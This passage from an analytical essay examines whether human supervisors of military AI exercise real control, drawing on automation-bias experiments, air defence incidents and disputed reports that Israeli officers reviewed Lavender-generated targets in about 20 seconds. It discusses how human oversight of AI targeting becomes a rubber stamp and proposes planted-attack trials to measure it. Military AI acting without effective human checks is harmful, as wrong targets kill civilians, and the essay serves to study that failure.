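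Rosbach and colleagues caution that a fixed countdown may not reproduce the pressure of a heavy caseload. That matters less for a veto, which does have a fixed countdown. A bigger problem is that the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. An expert who estimates 24 per cent one day might say 26 per cent two weeks later without the AI's help, and no group repeated the task unaided.

The experts rated their confidence at 3.64 out of five with the AI and 3.30 without it. They tended to be more confident in an AI-assisted estimate when they had relied on the AI more. Experts with longer careers relied on it less. If a force asks its supervisors whether a new display makes them feel confident, it will learn how well the display reassures them, but that is a poor guide to how many bad attacks they stop.

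### Control in name only

Critics of military AI argue that a person can have formal authority over an attack without any real influence on it. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, base this argument on 28 air defence systems, including four involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. They say that automation has gradually turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". For control to be meaningful, they argue, operators must understand how the system chooses targets, where it tends to fail, and the situation around the target, and they must be able to scrutinise the machine's choice. Operators should also be able to abort, which is the only one of these requirements that a stop button meets.

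Bode and Watts report that two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot missile batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq hit friendly aircraft. They also describe how an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. This case is closer to the supervisor's situation. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Their commanders had warned them of incoming cruise missiles, they couldn't get through to their superiors, and they apparently had no view of the wider air traffic. They should have been able to identify the airliner from its speed, height and position in a civilian corridor.

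It isn't clear whether the Iranian system was in automatic mode, but the official claim that the crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile suggests it wasn't. The case is therefore weak evidence about trust in machines, but better evidence of what people do when they have ten seconds, little context and a strong expectation of attack.

People can also be wrong to distrust a machine. Kahn and colleagues point to the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. In the truck example, a supervisor could similarly dismiss the swarm's warning about an ambulance. A test that rewarded supervisors for disagreeing with the machine would therefore be as misleading as one that rewarded agreement.

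At the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Anna Mysyshyn criticised reliance on approval buttons. According to Oliverio, she also questioned whether one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it caused harm. Her testimony was an argument rather than a measurement, but a force can measure each of the things she says people lack. It can plant mistakes to see whether the screen gives supervisors enough information to catch them, count the alerts that supervisors run out of time to assess, and check whether supervisors who challenge the system can stop every drone and are not punished if the veto proves needless.

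Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI cuts work that took hours or days to seconds. His statement and Mysyshyn's criticism could both be true, since he describes who has the authority and she asks whether they can use it well. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* fairly criticizes the debate about how much control is necessary as "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical".

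In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee says Ukrainian forces still find too many false positives to let drones attack without a human able to stop them. GZERO Media also reports a case in which software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, but people saw the mistake and nobody was killed. Those people had to confirm the target, which is consent rather than a veto, and one success doesn't show how many similar mistakes people missed.

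### The reported 20-second reviews in Gaza

The best-known claim about human control that is only nominal concerns Lavender, software that Israel used during its war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described it as an AI system for identifying people to assassinate (Fortune, 2024). The journalist Yuval Abraham writes that early in the war officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the reasons behind them or the raw intelligence (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). One source said that people typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

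Common Dreams quotes a source called B., who handled dozens of targets a day and claimed to have "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, +972 also reported that the army knew the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), they say they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. They say their information systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF say they direct strikes only at military targets and follow the rules on proportionality and precautions.

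Researchers also disagree about the early reports of decisions made in seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think these reports were probably wrong. They attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the Israeli systems, but finds that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. The Conversation cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence official called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all".

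Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible. Software that gathers data on 37,000 people could be a reasonable starting point if enough analysts then investigated each person, so the dispute is mainly about what happened after the software suggested a name. An order to examine every target independently doesn't prove that analysts did so, and a few anonymous sources can't establish what every unit did.

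If B. described the review accurately, what it checked was a bigger problem than how long it took. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and ten of those 100 are women. Checking only that the target is male stops the attacks on the ten women but lets through the other 90 mistakes, whether it takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes, because the reviewer approves every man, fighter or civilian. Lack of time may not fully explain why the check was so short. Sixty 20-second reviews take 20 minutes, although B. may have had other work to do.

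The reported reviewers had to consent to each bombing. If the account is accurate, consent can become a formality as well. Requiring it prevents an attack when the reviewer runs out of time, but offers little protection if the reviewer approves everything. The busy supervisor of the truck attack has six seconds, less than a third of the time spent on the reviews that +972's sources considered a rubber stamp. A clear picture of an ambulance might still lead the supervisor to stop that attack, but not if the supervisor has stopped looking at the display.

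### What training can change

Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful than the critics. They argue that military education and experience with AI can teach people to rely on it appropriately. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI. The cadets were more likely than the civilians to see beneficial uses for AI, but they tended to disagree that it is more accurate than humans, while the civilians tended to agree.

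The experiment can't establish that training caused the difference, because West Point selects its students and the researchers surveyed the cadets in 2025 but the civilians in 2022. After the researchers controlled for attendance at West Point, neither knowledge and experience of AI nor accuracy in the practice rounds had a significant effect on how often participants followed wrong advice. Discipline, motivation or selection may have protected the cadets, rather than what they knew about AI.

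Governments have nevertheless relied heavily on training to reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration that calls for such training. A provisional text from the UN expert group in May 2025 goes further and calls for states to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias. Trials with planted attacks would be one way to detect it.

A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A supervisor who trains with a swarm that is nearly always right may therefore learn to stop checking. Training exercises should include far more bad attacks than a real mission would, even though this makes them a poor measure of how supervisors will perform in war.

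Bode and Watts say rigorous training is necessary but "not a panacea", because even well-trained crews can have a limited understanding of the situation. A force could test whether training is enough by showing the same planted attacks to trained and untrained supervisors, half of them with the old display and half with the new one. If training is enough, trained supervisors should have a higher d′ with either display. If the old display leaves out the evidence or the window is too short, d′ should stay low however much the supervisors have practised.

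If trained supervisors with the better display still do more harm than cancelling every attack would, the swarm should wait for consent before attacking. Requiring consent can make a weapon too slow. After the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation before firing, and a source quoted by Bode and Watts says the decision "took Patriot out of the fight" because ballistic missiles arrive so quickly. A supervisor usually has more time to decide whether to attack a truck parked beside a farmhouse.
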